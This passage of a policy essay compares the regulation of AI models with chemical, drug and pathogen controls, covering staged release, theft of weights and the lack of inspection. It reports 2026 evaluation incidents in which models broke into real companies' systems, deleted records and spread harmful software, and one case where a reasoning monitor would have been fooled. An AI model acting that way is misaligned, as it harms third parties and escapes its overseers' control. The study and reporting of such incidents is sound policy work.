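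A guarded model is even easier to withdraw, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But published weights don't run out, and moving Kimi K3.1 Pro to Tier A wouldn't remove any private copies.

This difference affects how cautious the first decision should be. Suppose a regulator can allow publication now or wait for more tests. Waiting is worthwhile if:

p × d × L > b × t

Here p is the chance that the model is too dangerous to publish, and d is the chance that the tests would reveal the danger. L is the harm that publication would cause if the model were dangerous, b is the monthly benefit of open weights, and t is the wait in months.

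Suppose publishing a dangerous model would do $2 billion of harm, tests would catch the danger 60 per cent of the time, and open weights are worth $10 million a month, so a four-month wait costs $40 million. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 5 per cent, waiting prevents $60 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs. At 2 per cent, it prevents only $24 million, and the regulator should allow publication. The break-even point is about 3.3 per cent.

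A mistake with a hosted service costs less because the developer can shut the service down. If the same $2 billion of harm would build up evenly over two years, closing the service after one month would limit the loss to about $83 million.

Developers should therefore face strict duties at first, which can be relaxed as evidence arrives. Each round of careful testing that finds nothing lowers p, until further delay isn't worthwhile. Özcan and colleagues similarly favour opening a model only on credible evidence that the developer can mitigate its risks. But if nobody tests the model during the strict period, d is zero and the delay is pure loss. The rule also doesn't apply to every model, because L is small for a weak model and smaller than it looks for one that adds little to what people can already download.

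### What starting strict costs

Delay also harms some users, such as a company under attack that needs a capable model on its own machines that day. NTIA warns that restricting weights could slow safety research and push investment and talent to countries with looser rules. It expects narrow restrictions to do less damage than broad ones, which is a good reason to reserve the strict start for models that might score 3 or more for potency.

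Strict initial rules can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify relaxing them, as happened with marijuana research. Regulators may be slow to relax the rules even when the evidence is good, because the public will blame them much more readily for a disaster than for research that never happened. If American courts placed the burden of proof on the government, a regulator might have only a short time to make its case before it had to allow publication.

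### Staged release as a compromise

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and checks for problems before each new step. One commenter told NTIA that developers should not publish weights until a period of secured access had passed without substantial harm. A full sequence might be:

1. Independent testers try to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, with its safeguards removed.
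2. Vetted defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses.
3. The public uses it through a guarded service.
4. Approved researchers work with the weights on secure computers that block downloads.
5. Anyone can download the weights.

A regulator can reverse every step except the fifth, though it can't undo harm that has already happened or recover a leaked copy. To stop temporary restrictions from becoming permanent, the model could therefore move through the first four steps automatically if the regulator misses a deadline. The fifth step would always need a decision, and a developer could go to court if the regulator never made one.

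Each stage has to last long enough for people to learn something from it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Eleven days is enough to run benchmarks, but probably not to run a laboratory trial or repair much of the software the model could attack. But open models take four to seven months to catch up in cybersecurity, so holding back a leading model's weights for much longer than that may protect very little.

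A period without incidents on a service with safeguards is also weaker evidence that a model is safe to publish than it seems. Filters may have blocked attacks, and the worst users may have stayed away because the developer kept logs. Neither filters nor logs would restrain those users once they had downloaded the model. The first step therefore matters most when deciding whether to publish.

Staged release is still the best available compromise for a model with a potency of 3. It delays openness by some months to allow time for tests and give defenders a head start. For a model with a potency of 4, the sequence should stop at the fourth step unless new evidence lowers the score.

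### Moving a model up or down

After the first decision, certain events should lead a regulator to score a model again:

- Testers find a simple way past a service's safeguards.
- A new tool lets the model do something it couldn't do before.
- Somebody steals or leaks the weights.
- The developer loosens its vetting.
- A substitute appears that removes the case for a high benefit score.

Detecting these events requires monitoring. NTIA considered giving the government the capacity to monitor models continuously, but warned that this would be expensive, could burden small companies and might require them to disclose trade secrets. It would be cheaper to start by monitoring only models in Tiers A and B and any Tier C service whose weights would be in Tier A.

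Moving a guarded service to a stricter tier also has to be fast. The chemical weapons treaty's listing of Novichoks took effect about 27 months after the Salisbury attack, and that delay would be far too long for a model whose safeguards have just failed. The DEA can put a drug in Schedule I by temporary order for two years, extendable by one, while it gathers evidence for a permanent decision.

The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic quickly enough, but without warning and in an unpublished letter. The order restricted access by nationality, which the company couldn't check, so American users lost access too. A better emergency order would state which score had changed, restrict only the dangerous abilities where possible, and expire after perhaps 90 days unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons.

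When a model with public weights moves to a higher tier, the regulator has fewer choices. It can order hosts to filter or remove the model, warn the people who defend likely targets, and apply the new score to the developer's next release. Moving a model to a lower tier is simpler. For a guarded service, the regulator can relax one duty at a time and restore it if misuse rises. If the weights are still private, a lower tier may allow the developer to publish them, so the regulator should demand stronger evidence before lowering the tier than before relaxing a service's checks.

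## Where the comparison with chemicals and drugs fails

Chemical and drug laws are designed for dangerous substances that come in measurable amounts, do nothing until somebody uses them and can't be in two places at once. An AI model has none of these properties. Most of the differences require changing one step of the scheme, but the lack of any inspectorate is a more serious problem.

### A model has no quantity

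Many duties in the Chemical Weapons Convention apply only above a certain quantity, because a small amount of a chemical can do only limited harm. But using an AI model doesn't use up its weights, and one copy on a rented server can answer thousands of people. The first public copy therefore matters far more than later ones, which add very little risk.

Regulators also can't use quantity to catch people who lie about why they want an AI model. A stock of nerve agent can be too large for its stated purpose, but a single copy of a model is equally useful to a hospital and an attacker.

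Computing power is the obvious substitute for the quantity of a chemical or drug, because it can be measured in amounts. The European Union's AI Act already takes into account the computing used to train a model, but that is only a rough guide to potency and doesn't show how much the model is later used. The computing used to run a model is closer to a drug's quantity, since more of it allows more attempts at a task.

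GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each. At an illustrative $3 an hour per processor, that rents eight processors for about 42 hours. Plenty of ordinary software companies use that much, so a threshold low enough to flag one attack would flag them too. Carrying out 1,000 such attacks in a month would take about 460 processors running day and night, and a cloud company could reasonably ask a new customer why they needed so many.

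The computing power used to run a model can therefore stand in for a chemical's or drug's weight when the danger lies in the number of attacks, but not when one successful attack would be a catastrophe. Any threshold would also need lowering as models needed less computing power. Regulators would have to drop most quantity thresholds from the duties, but they could keep the tiers because the grid doesn't use quantity.

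### Harm that nobody intended

The accessibility score is based on the assumption that harm begins with someone who wants to cause it. In 2026 several developers found that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions were to break into a fictional company, but the test machines had an internet connection that they weren't supposed to have. The same contractor, Irregular, was involved in the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta.

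Anthropic counts four incidents, each with a different Claude model. In one, the model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. In another, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published, and the model then got into a security company's database. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta had confirmed a similar case and promised a full retrospective.

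Nobody at these companies wanted to attack a real target. Only the developers and their contractor were using the models, so access was also about as restricted as it can be and would score 0 or 1 on the access scale.

The companies disagree about what went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, blamed the test set-up more than the models. By September, the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Google does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment. It says Gemini did no damage and stopped once it worked out that the systems belonged to real companies.

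Gemini's stopping is perhaps less reassuring than it sounds. One of Anthropic's models also stopped, but when the company reran that episode from different points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

The earlier formula for expected harm starts with the number of people who would try an attack, which here was zero. Unintended harm needs a separate sum:

unintended harm = number of runs × chance of an incident per run × harm per incident

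In its first review, Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43. The rate could be much higher among runs with a live connection, since many of the reviewed runs may not have had one. It is probably much lower in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

Developers can also reduce the chance that a model does harm in any one run. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world.

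Chemicals also cause accidents. The gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984 came from a pesticide factory, and the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't list it. Governments rely on factory safety rules for that kind of danger, and those rules depend on how well a plant contains its chemicals.

An AI scheme can do something similar by replacing one score. For loss of control, the grid should use exposure instead of access, which is how much the model can affect before a person approves or stops it. A model with a potency of 4 for loss of control would then be in Tier C in a sealed laboratory and in Tier A with unrestricted use of the internet.

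Testing is a problem for the scheme because evaluators have to switch off a model's safeguards to measure its potency. Anthropic's models were running without the filters and monitoring that protect its public services. The company found that the filters on Fable 5, its public model at the time, would have blocked the three main incidents. But a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. Containment therefore has to be mandatory from the first test, before the model has a tier.

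### Materials still matter, except in cyberattack

A poison harms whoever swallows it, but a model's advice on making one does harm only if someone has the ingredients, equipment and skill to use it. In Active Site's trial, for example, novices with AI models did no better at laboratory work than those without.

This difference helps regulators, because it gives them another place to stop an attack. In a simplified form:

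chance of success = k × m

Here k is the chance that a would-be attacker has a workable plan, and m is the chance that someone with such a plan can get the materials and make it work. Suppose AI raises k from 2 to 20 per cent while m stays at 10 per cent. The chance of success, k times m, rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent. Controls on materials that cut m to 1 per cent would return it to 0.2 per cent. These controls would work whichever model the attacker had used, including one downloaded years earlier.

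RAND proposed nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, including disrupting access to materials and looking for signs of misuse, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. RAND also considers a well-prepared public health system a deterrent. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

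However, the two chances aren't independent. A model might help someone find a substitute for a controlled ingredient, as makers of amphetamine-type drugs did without AI. RAND's team is also studying how AI agents could reduce the expertise needed, which would raise both m and k.

Potency scores also depend on these outside controls, because what people can do with a model's help depends partly on what they can buy. If companies that make DNA to order stopped screening their customers, a biology model's score could rise from 2 to 3 even though the model hadn't changed. Evaluators should therefore record which controls they assumed.

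Very few of these physical limits apply to cyberattacks. An attacker needs a computer, a connection and a target with a flaw. In the test incidents, models got into real systems without a person guiding each step. Physical limits matter only in special cases, such as an attempt to damage machinery at a power station, where the attacker may need to know how that particular plant works.

In a cyberattack, the closest equivalent to a controlled ingredient is a software flaw, which defenders can repair. But flaws are spread across millions of machines, and many owners are slow to install repairs. If two downloadable models were both in Tier B, one for biology and the other for cyberattack, governments could regulate ingredient suppliers only for the first. For the second, a Tier B classification should lead to early warnings for software makers and help for organisations that can't repair their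 systems quickly.

### Theft can open a guarded model overnight

Security specialists rate the protection of model weights on a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report. Level 1 protection withstands amateurs, level 3 withstands criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

In early December, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level 3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps doing some level 4 work. The two estimates are consistent, though neither is official. *AI labs hire from US intelligence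 to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies know they are targets and have been hiring from American intelligence agencies.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weaker evidence that no theft has occurred than it would be for a chemical. A stolen drum of phosgene would be missing from the factory's stock, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so the developer may never notice.

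A government that stole Mythos's weights would probably keep them secret, so the public's access would hardly change, but one well-funded user would have the full model with no safeguards. If a thief or an insider posted the weights online, the access score would rise from 1 to 4 within days.

The danger from theft of a model's weights shrinks once people can download an equally capable model. If the chance of theft were 5 per cent a year, it would be about 2 to 3 per cent over the four to seven months that open models take to catch up in cybersecurity. But the weights exist before the first customer uses the model, so the duty to protect them should begin during training.

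A rival can also copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, without stealing the model itself. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of training their models on billions of tokens from American ones. The six include Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3. If the agencies are right, companies are using guarded services to build open models, which then make guarding those services less useful. An assessment of a service should therefore cover how well it detects customers who collect answers in bulk.

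The scheme already accounts for the risk of theft by giving a model's weights their own provisional tier, which is Tier A for Mythos 5.2. Deciding what Tier A should require is harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a standard for level 5, but on the estimates above neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could meet it soon. A regulator could require level 3 immediately and set dates for levels 4 and 5. Until then, even a conscientious developer's model would be exposed to theft by the most capable governments.

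### Nobody inspects AI developers

AI has some national laws and voluntary promises, but nothing like the chemical treaty's near-universal membership, compulsory declarations and inspectors. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no way to verify whether developers followed their own safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. They cited Meta, which had released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

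The test incidents show how much depends on what companies choose to look for and report, whereas a treaty could have set a deadline for reporting. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed any intrusion. Anthropic's earliest case dates from January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Irregular says it notified the laboratories concerned in late July. Google publicly confirmed its three cases on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

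METR's investigation of the Claude incidents is the closest thing to an inspection so far. Anthropic agreed to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its staff discuss confidential information. But the agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. OPCW inspectors don't need a factory owner to invite them. RUSI (2026) defines a third-party evaluation as one by an organisation distinct from the developer. Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro would meet this modest standard even though DeepSeek paid for them.

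Inspectors could check a guarded service's logs, its vetting of users and its protection of the weights. They could also visit the large data centres that developers need to train leading models. They could not search for private copies of a published model, because a copy fits on a few disks and could be anywhere.

Near-universal membership matters more for AI than for chemicals. A country outside the chemical treaty mainly threatens people its weapons can reach, but a country outside an AI agreement could make a dangerous model available worldwide by uploading its weights once. If ten developers in different countries could each build a Tier A model, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its weights private for a year, the chance that all ten would keep them private is about 35 per cent.

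This problem comes closest to defeating the scheme. A country can still enforce the tiers on services that operate there, and defenders can still use the tiers to learn what capabilities they face. But the rule that Tier A weights must stay private protects people only if every capable developer obeys it, whereas a drug law can do some good even if a neighbouring country ignores it.

### Pathogens and published software

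Rules on dangerous pathogens already have to work without quantity thresholds, because viruses copy themselves and a tiny sample can grow into a large one. American rules exempt small amounts of certain toxins but not of live viruses.

Pathogen rules are also designed for accidents. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. Scientists at the site were working to protect farms from the disease, much as Irregular's tests were meant to make models safer. Laboratories give each organism a risk group, which is close to potency, and each workplace a biosafety level, which is close to exposure. These ratings are a clearer guide than a drug schedule to handling a dangerous model during tests.

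In other ways the comparison with pathogens overstates the danger. A virus can spread without anyone's help, while weights normally spread because people copy them and find computers to run them. Anthropic reported that Claude didn't copy itself out of the test environment in any of the first three incidents. Rules written for smallpox would also forbid far too much if applied to open models, because hardly anyone needs a live dangerous virus but a great many people use open models harmlessly.

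Published software is a better comparison than chemicals or drugs for how AI models can be copied and modified. Anyone can change an open-source program and pass on the new version, and no government can collect all the copies. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. People published it anyway, and the government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000. Online banking and shopping now depend on encryption, so the episode also shows the risk of judging a technology's benefits too early.

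But a model's potency is harder to judge than a program's. Programmers usually know what they have written a program to do, and others can check by reading the code. Moonshot's model became good at hacking although nobody had tried to teach it, and nobody can reliably find such an ability by reading the weights. Repairs also work differently, because most people install a corrected program to protect themselves, while an attacker has no reason to replace a model that answers everything with one that refuses harmful requests.

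Pathogen rules are therefore more useful for deciding how to test and store a powerful model, and the history of software is more useful for predicting what a restriction can achieve after a model is published. Neither helps much with weighing a model's danger against its benefits, and the 1971 drug convention is still the better guide for that.
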